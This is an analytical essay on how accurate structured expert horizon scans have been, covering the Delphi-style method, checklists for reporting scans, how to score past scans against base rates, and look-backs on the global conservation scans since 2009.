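# How accurate structured expert horizon scans have been, and what that means for AI risk

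## What a structured horizon scan is and what it promises

A horizon scan is a systematic search for developments that few people in a field know about yet and that could matter to it in the coming years. In a structured scan, a panel of experts collects possible developments, scores them in private, discusses the strongest ones and publishes a short list. The list describes each development, called an issue, in about a paragraph. Conservation scientists, health services, governments and researchers who study threats to human survival all run such scans. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, for example, has produced them since 2017, according to the introductory note to *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, by Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024).

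A horizon scan is meant to give people time to prepare. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* cites the arrival of biofuels in North America and the European Union as the sort of sudden change that might be less likely to surprise conservationists if it were identified early. Whether a scan gives that warning depends partly on its accuracy, and accuracy depends on what the panel claimed. Panels usually claim less than a reader of the list might assume.

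### Scans and forecasts

A forecast can turn out wrong in a way that everyone recognises. In *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of methods for anticipating biological invasions, Hulme (2024) gives the example of whether foot and mouth disease will establish itself in New Zealand's livestock by 31 December 2025. This question suits a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs and the price serves as a probability. Anyone could settle it on 1 January 2026 because it specifies an event, a place and a deadline.

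*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues) includes appetite-suppressing drugs among its issues. People who take these drugs eat less beef and less processed food. If the change lasts and spreads, it could slow the expansion of pasture and reduce the area under crops. The panel notes that nobody has yet documented a direct effect on land use, and it gives no probability, year or number of hectares. If by 2036 beef consumption has dipped in two rich countries but pasture has kept expanding elsewhere, careful readers could disagree about whether the issue had emerged.

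Forecasting and scanning also rest on different assumptions. *The Futures Toolkit* (UK Government Office for Science, 2024) explains that most forecasting models project past trends forward on a fixed view of how the system works, so they become unreliable over longer periods as the world changes. Scanning belongs to a family of methods that allow for change in the system itself, which makes them less precise. The official British definition of scanning, repeated in the Office's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, covers identifying potential threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities to allow better preparedness, but does not mention likelihood.

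Sutherland and colleagues, who run scans, write that a scan "can only ever be an exercise looking at what could plausibly happen". Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), a news article on the same scan, likens the list to a risk register and says that scanning is meant to improve preparedness rather than accuracy.

That defence is fair up to a point, since nobody can fault a panel for badly calibrated probabilities when it gave none. But preparedness still requires some kind of accuracy. An agency that prepares for 15 issues has less time and money for everything else, so the preparation is worthwhile only if the listed issues matter more often than the ones left off, or matter much more when they do arrive. It is also harder to check whether a scan improved preparedness than whether it was accurate. An outsider can look up what happened to an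 issue, but Sutherland and colleagues concede that it is not possible to determine whether the issue's appearance in a scan affected that outcome.

Hulme suggests that scanners sort issues by whether they are likely to emerge within five years, in five to ten years, or later. This would take little effort. Such bands fall well short of a forecast, but decision-makers could use them to see how long they have, and later reviewers would know when to check back.

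### The conservation scan for 2026, step by step

The conservation series began in 2009, and the 2026 edition is its seventeenth. It uses a modified Delphi method. In standard Delphi, a panel anonymously scores the same questions over several rounds, with feedback between rounds; the modified version adds open discussion. Wintle and colleagues treat repetition and anonymity as the core of the method. A junior participant can give a professor's favourite idea a low score without anyone knowing, and can change a score after hearing the arguments.

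Twenty-six scientists, practitioners and policymakers each submitted two to five issues, which they found through their own research or by asking people in their networks. They consulted an estimated 700 people, a little over a tenth of them from outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. The resulting 96 issues were therefore ones that the participants or their contacts happened to have noticed.

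The organisers first removed six issues about the current realignment of funding, which they judged to be outside the scan's scope. They also merged two pairs of near-duplicates, which left 88 issues. Every participant then scored all 88 alone and in confidence, from 1 to 1000, on novelty and on potential impact on global biodiversity in the next five to ten years. The organisers gave out the list in three different orders so that participants wouldn't all be scoring the same issues when they were tired.

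They then converted each participant's scores into ranks from 1 to 88, because people use a wide scale differently. One participant's 600 may express the same enthusiasm as another's 900. Ranking removes that difference, but it also discards the size of the gaps between scores. An issue ends up one place ahead of the next whether the participant considers it far more important or only slightly more important.

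The organisers then merged another pair of issues and replaced two others with the next in the ranking, one because it raised ethical concerns and the other because an earlier scan had covered it. They also asked participants which issues they had already heard of, and counted three as too familiar because more than 55% knew them. Organisers check this because, in the experience of Wintle and colleagues, panels drift towards well-known and important topics even when asked for novel ones. Participants could still argue for bringing back a familiar or low-ranked issue, and one returned this way, which made 35 for discussion.

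The workshop took place in September 2025, with 23 people in the room and three online. Each participant had looked into four or five issues beforehand, none of them their own. In this series the organisers usually give an issue to people who are not specialists in it, in the hope that they bring fewer preconceptions; the specialists will speak up anyway. The panel debated each issue and scored it again from 1 to 1000 as soon as its discussion ended. The organisers converted these scores into ranks too, and the 15 issues with the best median ranks formed the published list. (Two of the submissions turned out to be the work of generative AI. The panel examined them more strictly, and neither made the final 15.)

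Ranking issues by their median score favors those with broad support. Suppose 10 of the 26 participants rank an issue first out of 35 and the other 16 rank it twentieth. Its median rank is 20, so it will probably miss the list, even though more than a third of the panel thought it the most important issue. If only a few specialists can see a development coming, they have to persuade the generalists in a single conversation to get it on the list.

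The scoring criteria also shape the list. The panel scored issues on novelty and impact but not on likelihood, though likelihood may have come up in discussion, so the top-ranked issue is not necessarily the most likely to happen. Little-known issues have an advantage on novelty but almost always have little evidence behind them, so a fair number should come to nothing even if the panel does its job well. For example, the 2026 list includes mirror biomolecules, which are mirror-image versions of natural molecules that might one day allow the construction of mirror cells. The panel calls the feasibility of such cells uncertain.

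An issue's absence from the list is just as easy to misread. The panel left cuts to research and conservation funding out of the 15 because they are already happening and widely discussed, so a reviewer in 2036 would be wrong to count them as something the panel failed to see.

The order of issues in a list can suggest priorities the panel didn't intend. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* presents its ten priority issues by theme instead of ranking them, because a ranking might make the lower ones look less urgent.

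### Exploratory scans and candidate-list scans

The conservation scan is exploratory, meaning that participants may propose anything, so no complete list of candidates exists. Other scans, most clearly those for invasive species, rank candidates from a known pool. Assessors start with databases of species that have become invasive somewhere in the world and pick out those that could plausibly reach and survive in their own region. They then score each species for the likelihood and consequences of an invasion and agree on a ranked list.

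Hulme objects to calling a ranking of known species a horizon scan. On a strict definition, a horizon scan looks for faint early signs of issues at the margins of current thinking. Such a ranking is a near-term survey of existing data, which Hulme prefers to call "environmental scanning". Many researchers who draw up these rankings still call them horizon scans. The distinction matters when comparing track records, because the two kinds of scan have different aims and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

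When a scan starts from a list of candidates, its accuracy is fairly easy to define. If a panel flags 10 species from a pool of 100, a reviewer can check ten years later which of the 100 have arrived, including those the panel didn't flag, and calculate how much better the panel did than a random draw. Measures for this, such as sensitivity and predictive value, are covered with the scoring of past scans. The check can miss some arrivals, because a species can be present for years before anyone records it.

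An exploratory scan allows only part of that calculation. A reviewer can follow the 15 published issues and look for important developments that the panel did not name. Nobody can count the developments that the panel left off and that never happened, because there is no limit to them. The issues that the panel considered and dropped might serve as a substitute. Comparing what happened to them with what happened to the chosen 15 would be a good test of whether the scoring adds anything, but the published article describes only the 15.

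Exploratory issues also tend to happen by degrees. "Digital twins transform modeling", another item from the 2026 list, could come partly true in many ways, whereas a species is either established in a country or not. Somebody has to judge how far each issue has progressed, which introduces further error.

Candidate lists are clear, but they can leave out important species. A species with no record of invading anywhere is unlikely to be in the database, so nobody scores it. A panel could therefore rank its pool perfectly and still give no warning of the invader that does the most damage. The ranking can also depend on whether assessors add or multiply their scores. If they score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, a species with a 5 and a 1 ties with a species that has two 3s when they add the scores (6 against 6), but falls well behind when they multiply them (5 against 9). Published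 assessments use both methods. According to Hulme, the choice can have a major effect on the ranking, and the general view favours multiplication.

### Who runs scans repeatedly

In conservation, the annual global series has run since 2009, and there are now regional scans too. Researchers on invasive species have made ranked alert lists for the United States, Europe and parts of Africa. Health services scan for new drugs and devices before they reach the market, often to plan for pricing and reimbursement. However, *Ready for the future?*, a survey of scanning systems for medicines, found that only a few European countries have advanced ones. In national technology foresight, governments ask experts which technologies are coming. Japan was an early adopter in the 1970s. Governments also keep lists of risks, sometimes with permanent scanning offices such as Singapore's Risk Assessment and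 Horizon Scanning programme. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* does something similar for business by surveying experts.

Methods do not always transfer between these fields, or even within one. *Looking at the fringes of MedTech innovation* (Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Beyer and colleagues, 2023) points out that what works for medicines does not suit medical devices, which are developed and regulated differently. Conservation panels look for both threats and opportunities, while biomedical scanners lean towards promising innovations, so a record of spotting useful drugs is weak evidence of skill at spotting dangers.

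### How seldom scanners report and test their methods

In *Scanning the horizon* (2019), Hines, Yu and colleagues tried to find out which horizon scanning methods work best in health and biomedicine. They searched two large medical databases and other literature from 2008 to 2018, found 413 papers and kept 101. Deciding which papers to include was difficult. The two researchers who screened them had an agreement of 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and a third researcher had to recheck the rejected papers.

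The review describes many ways to collect, filter and rank early signs of change. Organisations reported the details and performance of their scans too inconsistently for a detailed evaluation. So few had assessed their own performance that Hines and colleagues thought it premature to recommend any single approach and suggested combining two or more. The review also lists what a long-term evaluation would examine, including the accuracy of the projections, how early the scanners detected each technology, and which ranking criteria had best signalled its eventual impact.

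If anything, the sample probably makes the field look more careful about method than it is. The review could find only organisations that publish in journals, and these are likely to be more careful than those that scan informally or keep their results private.

Reporting was still patchy in 2026. In *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026) drew up a 35-item checklist and applied it to 17 reports that their own institution, the UK's national horizon scanning centre for health, had issued between 2017 and 2024. Twenty of the items scored below 50%. The reports always gave a rationale and inclusion criteria, but only 38% presented the search strategy and 46% the selection process. Some of the lowest scores are less serious than they look, because the team adapted the checklist from one for reviews of published evidence, and items such as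 the risk of bias in individual studies are a poor fit for a scan of unfinished technologies. The score of zero for registering a protocol is harder to excuse, because without an advance record of what the scanners were looking for and how they would choose, a later reviewer has to reconstruct the claim before testing it.

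## How to score a past scan

To score a past scan, a reviewer fixes the pool of candidates, writes down what counts as each one happening, and sets a time window. People who were not on the panel then judge which candidates happened. The reviewer sorts the candidates into a four-cell table by whether the panel flagged them and whether they happened, then compares the result with the base rate, which is the share of all candidates that happened. Most of the time goes into the decisions before the arithmetic, which itself takes only minutes. Two careful reviewers who make those decisions differently can reach quite different verdicts on the same scan.

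### Pool, criteria and time window

The pool is everything the panel considered, including what it turned down. For a health scan, that means every drug or device the team looked at. Without the rejected items, reviewers can't tell whether the flagged ones did better than the rest. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues point out that health scanning teams still have no standard for reporting how they identify, select and prioritise technologies, so reviewers may have to ask the organisers for these records.

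The reviewer also has to decide what counts as one item. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes a check of the predictions in inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which were split into 172 statements. One was that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and another was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. An assessor who commented under the companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, had marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for a passage whose only bold claim had failed. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster, because if three statements make sense only when a fourth is true, an error in the fourth is counted four times.

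Each item then needs a resolution criterion, a rule written in advance for what will count as the issue having happened. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, and found many of them too vague to judge. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score (the level was about 370). A 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991 is harder, because it came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

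Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two data sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to guess. A good criterion therefore specifies the data source as well as the threshold.

The issues in horizon scans are often harder to pin down than these forecasts. Sutherland, Clout and colleagues listed the legalisation of recreational drugs in *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2015*. They wrote that legal cocaine might reduce the discharge of toxic chemicals into waterways, while legal cannabis might increase energy use. Almost any outcome would fit some part of the text. A reviewer can easily check whether more places legalised drugs, but it is much harder to establish whether wildlife gained or lost as a result, which is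 what a conservation panel cares about. The two questions can have different answers, so it is safest to score them separately and publish both scores.

Some issues cannot be scored. The same scan listed the sustainable intensification of high-yielding farms, which the panel itself described as prescribing no particular method or technology. A reviewer may have to exclude such an issue, but should say so. If 5 of 15 issues are unscorable and 6 of the other 10 happened, the success rate is 60% of the scorable issues but only 40% of the full list, and a reader who sees only the 60% will overrate the panel.

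Someone who already knows how an issue turned out will find it hard to write a neutral rule for scoring it. It helps if one person writes the criteria from the original text alone, before anybody looks up the outcomes.

The reviewer should take the time window from the panel's own horizon, for instance the next five to ten years. If the panel gave none, the reviewer should choose one before looking at any results. Predicted events that happen late are hard to score whichever window applies. Kurzweil predicted that solar power would reach a tipping point around 2010, and one reader defended the prediction by noting that Spain reached grid parity in 2012, meaning solar electricity cost no more there than power from the grid. A two-year delay is a near miss for a dated forecast, but it may do no harm to a warning, since it gives people longer to prepare.

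But a reviewer can't wait too long, because many plausible developments will happen anyway given enough decades. A reasonable compromise is to draw up the table twice, say after five and ten years, and record the year each hit arrived. When a panel has predicted dates, the error in years is also worth reporting. Doos (2016) compared predicted with actual licensing dates for new drugs in this way. Gradual changes, such as the spread of electric cars, have no arrival date unless the criterion sets a threshold.

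### Who should judge

Forecasters often score their own predictions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cautioned when it published figures on its own forecasting that the person who made a prediction typically also scored it. Kurzweil's self-assessment shows how this can go wrong. He defended a prediction about how many computers people would typically have on and around their bodies by counting each core of a multi-core processor as a separate computer, a reading few outsiders would share. By one reader's summary, the volunteers judged a little under a third of the statements to be true, and Kurzweil apparently counted many of the others as essentially true.

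Outsiders make mistakes too. Another reader suggested that they may mark some correct predictions as wrong because they don't know how far the newest technologies have spread. The best judges know the field but had no part in the scan and have nothing to gain from the result.

Such people can be hard to find. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2015) planned an evaluation of the first American horizon scanning system for health care and gave the work to the research firm Mathematica. Mathematica was a subcontractor of the ECRI Institute, whose staff took part in the scanning. The agency planned to survey 67 experts and expected 54 to reply. They were to rate interventions that the system had flagged as potentially high-impact and others that it had not, which is the right design for filling all four cells of the table. But they were also to read one of the system's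 own reports, which could easily have pulled their ratings towards its conclusions. Ideally, judges should not know which items the panel flagged.

The experts were also to rate the *potential* for high impact. Their ratings could show whether a second group of experts agreed with the scanners. Somebody would have to check the interventions' actual impact after some years of use to learn whether either group was right.

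Wide disagreement among independent judges about whether a forecast came true suggests that its criterion needs rewriting. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate 100 technology forecasts from a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with "Not Yet" in the middle. The experts differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most on clear items, such as satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

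Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. But an average can hide disagreement. If four judges choose 2 ("Okay") and four choose 4 ("Oops"), the average is 3 ("Not Yet"), which none of them chose. The spread of ratings should therefore appear next to the average.

Volunteers also drop out. In the check of Kurzweil's predictions, 18 people offered to help and 9 did. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so the unjudged ones were not always those at the end of the book.

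### The two-by-two table

The clearest worked example comes from the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which gave the health service early notice of new technologies. Simpson and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, compared the centre's predictions of impact with expert opinion three to five years later. They reported a sensitivity of 71%, a specificity of 73%, a positive predictive value of 14% and a negative predictive value of 98%. The counts below are a reconstruction from those percentages:

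| | Had the impact | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 hits | 31 false alarms | 36 |
| Not flagged | 2 misses | 84 correct rejections | 86 |
| Total | 7 | 115 | 122 |

These counts reproduce all four figures. So do some neighbouring tables, with 30 to 32 false alarms and 80 to 88 correct rejections, but the differences are too small to affect anything that follows. The measures are simple fractions of the cells:

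| Measure | Formula | UK centre |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 5/7 = 71% |
| Specificity | correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + false alarms) | 84/115 = 73% |
| Positive predictive value | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 5/36 = 14% |
| Negative predictive value | correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses) | 84/86 = 98% |
| Base rate | (hits + misses) ÷ all candidates | 7/122 = 6% |

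Sensitivity is the share of important technologies that the centre had flagged, so it matters most to someone who fears missing one. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged technologies that turned out to be important, so it matters most to someone deciding how seriously to take each warning. The two are easy to confuse. AHRQ's plan, for example, describes sensitivity as the experts' agreement that the flagged interventions were high-impact, which on the usual definitions is the positive predictive value. Figures from different evaluations may therefore have different denominators and not be comparable, even when they are both called sensitivity.

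### Comparing with the base rate

The centre's positive predictive value was 14%, so about six out of seven technologies it flagged did not have the impact in question. This was still better than the expected result of picking at random, because only about 6% of all the technologies had that impact. A health service that picked 36 at random would have expected about two hits, and the centre got five. Among the technologies the centre did not flag, about 2% had the impact. Whether 14% is high enough to act on depends on how much preparation costs.

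The predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, even when the scanners' skill stays the same:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the UK centre's sensitivity and specificity, a base rate of 1% would give a positive predictive value of about 3%, and a base rate of 30% would give 53%. A scan for rare disasters will therefore have a much lower positive predictive value than a scan for common events, even if both panels have the same sensitivity and specificity.

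Overall accuracy, the share of all candidates that the scanners classified correctly, is a particularly bad guide when the events are rare. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, describes how Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States in March 1884 and claimed 95.6% to 98.6% accuracy. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%. The UK centre's accuracy score has the same problem. The centre classified 89 of the 122 technologies correctly, or 73%, but a useless scan that flagged nothing would have scored 94%.

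For this reason, meteorologists distinguish accuracy from skill. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification* defines skill as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference forecast, such as random chance, no change from present conditions, or the long-run average. For a horizon scan with a known pool, the base rate is the reference.

Sensitivity is just as easy to inflate if nobody reports the false alarms. A panel that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value equal to the base rate. Less extreme versions occur in practice. Glahn (2005) discusses a study by Brooks of tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service. Brooks found that the change between the early and late 1990s was consistent with forecasters lowering their threshold for issuing a warning, which mainly raised the share of tornadoes they caught but also produced somewhat more false alarms. A scanning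 office that lengthened its list would raise its sensitivity in the same way, without getting better at spotting important developments.

The UK result also depends on only seven technologies that had the impact, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 36% to 92%. The centre may have caught nearly all the important technologies it considered, or it may have missed most of them. Luck alone is a less likely explanation for the five hits, since a random choice of 36 technologies would have produced five or more only about 2% of the time. But if the experts had changed their minds about a single hit, that figure would have been 6%. Other tests in this field are also small. For *Selecting new health technologies for evaluation*, Douw and Vondeling (2007) asked six Danish oncologists about 19 cancer drugs.

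### What a high negative predictive value leaves out

The UK evaluation's negative predictive value of 98% is easy to misread. It means that 98% of the technologies the centre didn't flag went on to have little impact. But most new technologies have little impact, so a random set of unflagged ones would have scored about 94%, and the centre's judgement added roughly four percentage points.

A larger problem is that the table may contain only technologies that the centre considered. A reviewer who starts from the centre's files will not find a technology the centre never heard of. Suppose ten other technologies had the same kind of impact and the centre overlooked them all. The published negative predictive value would still be 98%, but true sensitivity would be 5 out of 17, or 29%. Nobody knows how many technologies the centre overlooked, if any. The 98% therefore gives some assurance about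 the technologies the centre examined and set aside, but very little about technologies it never considered.

To find important developments that a scan overlooked, a reviewer has to start from the outcomes. Someone who has not seen the scan uses spending data, annual reviews or interviews to list the developments that proved important over the period, and only then checks which of them the scanners flagged, rejected or never considered. AHRQ's plan included a partial version of this, a review of whether the system should have identified some interventions earlier. It helps the organisers to know which developments were rejected and which were never considered, because better scoring might rescue the first group, while the second calls for wider searching.

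### Warnings that prevent what they warn of

A successful warning can look like a mistake. Suppose horizon scanners warn that an expensive new drug will strain hospital budgets, and the health service restricts its use in response. The strain never comes, so the reviewer records a false alarm. If every warning led to a response that fully prevented the problem, the positive predictive value would be zero. Conversely, a prediction that a technology will succeed can help make itself true, because a place on a prominent list may attract the money the technology needs.

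If warnings prevented a major impact in 5 of the UK centre's 31 apparent false alarms, its positive predictive value would rise from 14% to 28% and its sensitivity from 71% to 83%. But a panel could claim this about any failed warning, so a reviewer should accept it only with evidence that somebody who knew of the warning took specific action before the harm was expected, and that the action could plausibly have changed the outcome. The case is stronger if the harm did occur in places where nobody acted.

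Conservation scanners have offered examples of influence that fall short of this. Sutherland and colleagues note that their panel raised the environmental effects of nanosilver in 2010, and that a scientific committee of the European Commission published an opinion on the subject in 2014. The 2011 scan discussed nitrogen trifluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas, which was added in 2013 to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard for reporting emissions. But emerging trends tend to become visible from many sources at once, so the scans may not have contributed to either response, and neither case shows that a warning prevented any harm.

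When a predicted problem did not occur but may have been prevented, it is practical to score the prediction twice, first as a false alarm and then as a hit if there is good evidence of prevention. If the panel looks skilled only on the second score, readers should be told.

### Scans without a pool

An exploratory scan has no complete list of candidates, so a reviewer can't count the issues it correctly left out, and therefore can't calculate specificity, negative predictive value or a base rate. The reviewer can still calculate the share of published issues that happened, and can roughly estimate sensitivity by comparing the scan with an independent list of important developments. That estimate depends on who drew up the list and how long it is.

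For each hit, the reviewer can also measure lead time, the time between the warning and the moment the issue became important or widely known. This helps avoid crediting a scan for issues that were already well known. Sutherland and colleagues think their scans probably often coincide with political and public awareness of a topic rather than prompt it. If newspapers were already covering an issue when the panel listed it, the listing still counts as a hit but had little value as a warning.

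The missing base rate is harder to replace. Albright's judges rated about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts as accurate, but Muehlhauser says it is hard to tell how good that is, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were. The figure does suggest that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, since they appear to have expected 90% to 95% of the forecasts to come true. Most horizon scans can't be checked for overconfidence this way, because their panels give no probabilities.

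Muehlhauser suggests that organisers could build in a baseline from the start, either a poll of broadly educated people about the same statements or a simple extrapolation of existing trends. The poll has to take place at the time of the scan, because people asked years later already know the answers. A ten-year-old scan can therefore usually be compared only with the proposals its own panel dropped. If the organisers of the 2015 conservation scan kept the descriptions of all 83 topics, judges could rate them without knowing which 15 made the list, though the result would not show whether the participants had proposed the right topics.

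## Conservation scans: what became of the issues flagged since 2009

The global conservation panel has reviewed all of its first list and parts of several later ones. The panel itself judged that 11 of the first 15 issues had at least moderate effects within ten years. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the figure leaves out any important developments the panel never listed.

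### The first list after ten years

*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues) described 15 issues that its panel had chosen in 2009. Almost a decade later, *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed all of them. According to Wintle and colleagues, the reviewers wrote a short account of what had happened to each issue and counted the scientific papers and news articles that mentioned it in the years before and after the scan. They then scored how much each issue's importance had changed, using a Delphi-style exercise like the one that had produced the list.

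Five issues had widespread effects. They included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones and similar sensors to collect environmental data. Six issues had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged. *Conservation issues on the horizon*, a blog post by two of the organisers (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019), lists changes in denitrifying bacteria, the microbes that turn nitrates into gas, among the disappointments.

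The success rate is therefore 33% if only widespread effects count, 73% if moderate effects count too, and 80% if low effects also count. The 33% figure is the most reliable, because few people would dispute that microplastics became a major issue, whereas "moderate" is much more open to judgement. With only 15 issues, chance also matters. Treating them as a sample of what such a panel might list gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 89% around the 73% figure.

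Retellings have slightly overstated the result. The review's summary said cautiously that five topics "appeared to have had widespread salience and effects". *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* says the same five have become major global issues. Sutherland and Ockendon wrote in their blog post that almost all the issues had increased in importance, although only 11 or 12 of the 15 had.

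Eight of the nine reviewers had been on the original panel, and the ninth, Nancy Ockendon, helped to organise a later scan, so none was an outsider. They reported failures and may well have judged fairly, but small differences in strictness could change the headline figure of 73% substantially. If independent judges had moved three of the six moderate issues down to low, it would have fallen to 53%.

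### Attention, awareness and effects

Article counts measure how much attention an issue gets, and an issue can get a lot of attention without having much effect on wildlife. So although anyone can repeat the counts, they don't reliably guard against lenient scoring.

Article counts also need a comparison, because the amount of published material grows anyway. Sutherland, Dias and colleagues mention in *A horizon scan of emerging global biological conservation issues for 2020* that the quantity of data on the internet doubles every two years, which would make it 32 times larger after a decade. The number of scientific papers and news stories grows more slowly, but an issue could still appear in far more articles in 2018 than in 2009 without receiving a larger share of coverage. A better measure would be the issue's share of all conservation articles, compared with the same share for topics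 that the panel rejected in 2009.

The scan itself can also add to the count of papers on a topic. Other publications have cited the article on the first scan 377 times, and some of them presumably mention its topics. They would make no visible difference to the count for microplastics, but a few dozen extra papers on an obscure subject could look like a trend.

A survey gives better evidence that the panel noticed some issues early. Researchers asked 12 conservation organisations in 2010, and again in 2018, whether they knew of each issue and were working on it. In 2010, 77% had not heard of microplastics, 54% of synthetic meat and 31% of mobile sensing. (These percentages fit 10, 7 and 4 out of 13 respondents better than any counts out of 12, so perhaps one organisation answered only the first time.) Most of these organisations therefore did not know about microplastics when the panel chose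 the issue, which later became one of the best known in their field.

By 2018 awareness had risen for all 15 issues, including the three that had not emerged, so growing awareness is a poor sign that an issue has become important. Organisations had also changed what they worked on, which is a better sign, and their involvement had grown most for microplastics and mobile sensing. The survey can't show that the scan contributed to these changes, because organisations could have heard about microplastics from the news by then.

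The scan costs so little that it can be worth running without a high success rate. Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget at £9,000, or £600 per published issue, though this presumably leaves out most of the participants' time. Five major issues out of 15 looks like good value at that price, as long as nobody spends heavily on the other ten before there is better evidence.

### Why the later look-backs give no hit rate

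In each new edition, the panel now includes a short look-back at its list from ten years earlier. Together, the look-backs at the lists for 2014, 2015 and 2016 cover 22 of the 45 issues, and the panel chose which ones.

The look-back at *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* covers eight issues and is the most candid of the three. Conservationists have removed invasive mammals from larger areas of island, as the panel expected, though in fewer operations. Genetic methods of controlling invasive species have advanced considerably in the laboratory but have seldom been used in the field. Probiotics for amphibians are still in laboratory tests, and seaweed remains only a possible source of biofuel.

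With no written resolution criterion for another 2014 issue, a fungal disease of snakes, the panel relied on how scientists classified the disease. It concluded that the disease had apparently not emerged, because scientists still classed it as an "emerging" infectious disease in 2021. But a disease can be called emerging because it is spreading. A reviewer would want to know how many snake populations had the fungus in 2014 and in 2024, and whether those populations had declined.

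*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, by Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues, discusses eight issues from the 2015 list. They describe their look-back as a summary of issues "correctly identified as increasing in impact", but they call two of the eight difficult to judge: the reproducibility of environmental science and the system that lets foreign investors bring claims against governments under trade agreements.

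The evidence for the other six is uneven. Impact investment, which aims to benefit society as well as make a profit, reached US$1.16 trillion in 2022, but little of the money goes to biodiversity. A strict reviewer would count this as a hit on market growth but a failure, so far, for conservation. The panel also suggested that oil from algae might replace palm oil. Scientists have since developed a way to extract such oil, but it has not replaced palm oil, and industrial-scale production is still distant.

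The verdict on the panel's warning about Antarctic sea ice depends on when a reviewer checks it. In 2015 the panel warned that a marked decline in the ice would harm krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2021 that Antarctic sea ice had shown no significant trend between 1979 and 2020. A reviewer who checked the continent-wide record after five years would probably have called the warning a false alarm. But as of 2024, the three lowest minimum extents in the satellite record had all come after that assessment. Recent studies also suggest that krill populations have moved more than 1,000 km south, which supports the warning but does not show that the populations have shrunk.

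According to a highlight at the top of the 2025 article, many of the issues in the series do grow in importance, but the look-back can't be used to estimate how many. Six of the 2015 issues received a favourable verdict, and the other nine were unjudged or unmentioned. If all six were genuine hits, the success rate for the 2015 list would be between 40% and 100%, depending on the other nine. If a strict reviewer rejected two of the six, the lower limit would fall to 27%.

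A run of favourable look-backs is also weak evidence that the scans are accurate. If only half the issues on every list came to anything, each list would still supply seven or eight successes, enough to fill a box of this size every year. There may be innocent reasons for the selection, such as a lack of space. The panel also seems to favour old issues that connect with new ones, and its 2025 look-back starts with two that are closely related to that year's list. But this kind of selection also favours successes, because an issue the panel wants to return to has probably grown.

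In the 2026 edition, Sutherland and colleagues look back at six issues from the 2016 list. Each issue has two scores in the table, one for whether the development took place and one for whether the panel reports an effect on wildlife or conservation work.

| Issue on the 2016 list | Did it develop? | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | AI in general has advanced rapidly | New tools for conservation; a risk that funding will shift |
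| Ecological civilisation policies in China | Yes: by 2018, 15 provinces had marked out 0.61 million km² of protected zones | No figures for wildlife |
| Unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean | An international agreement has ruled it out since 2021 | Possibly harm avoided |
| Acoustic monitoring of illegal activity | Yes, quite rapidly | Some use in detecting poachers |
| Testosterone in rivers and seas | Human use has risen; no figures for concentrations in water | Low concentrations can affect aquatic life |
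| Satellite tracking of ships' identification signals | Yes | Better tracking of fishing, though much of it still goes unrecorded |

Only three of the six are clear hits on the first criterion. On the second, the panel reports useful tools and plausible risks but, unsurprisingly, no measured change in any wildlife population, since such changes are slow and hard to trace to one cause. Still, the panel selects issues for their potential impact on biodiversity, and the look-back contains almost no evidence about their actual impact.

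### Electric cars: a projection beaten or missed

The 2025 look-back presents electric cars as the clearest success, stating that adoption "has far exceeded projections". In 2015, people thought 2% of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020. Electric cars made up about 5% of sales in 2020 and 14% in 2022.

The projection, as the panel reports it, was about all the cars in the world, most of which were several years old in 2020, but the outcome is about new cars only. When a car technology is growing fast, its share of sales is much higher than its share of the cars on the road.

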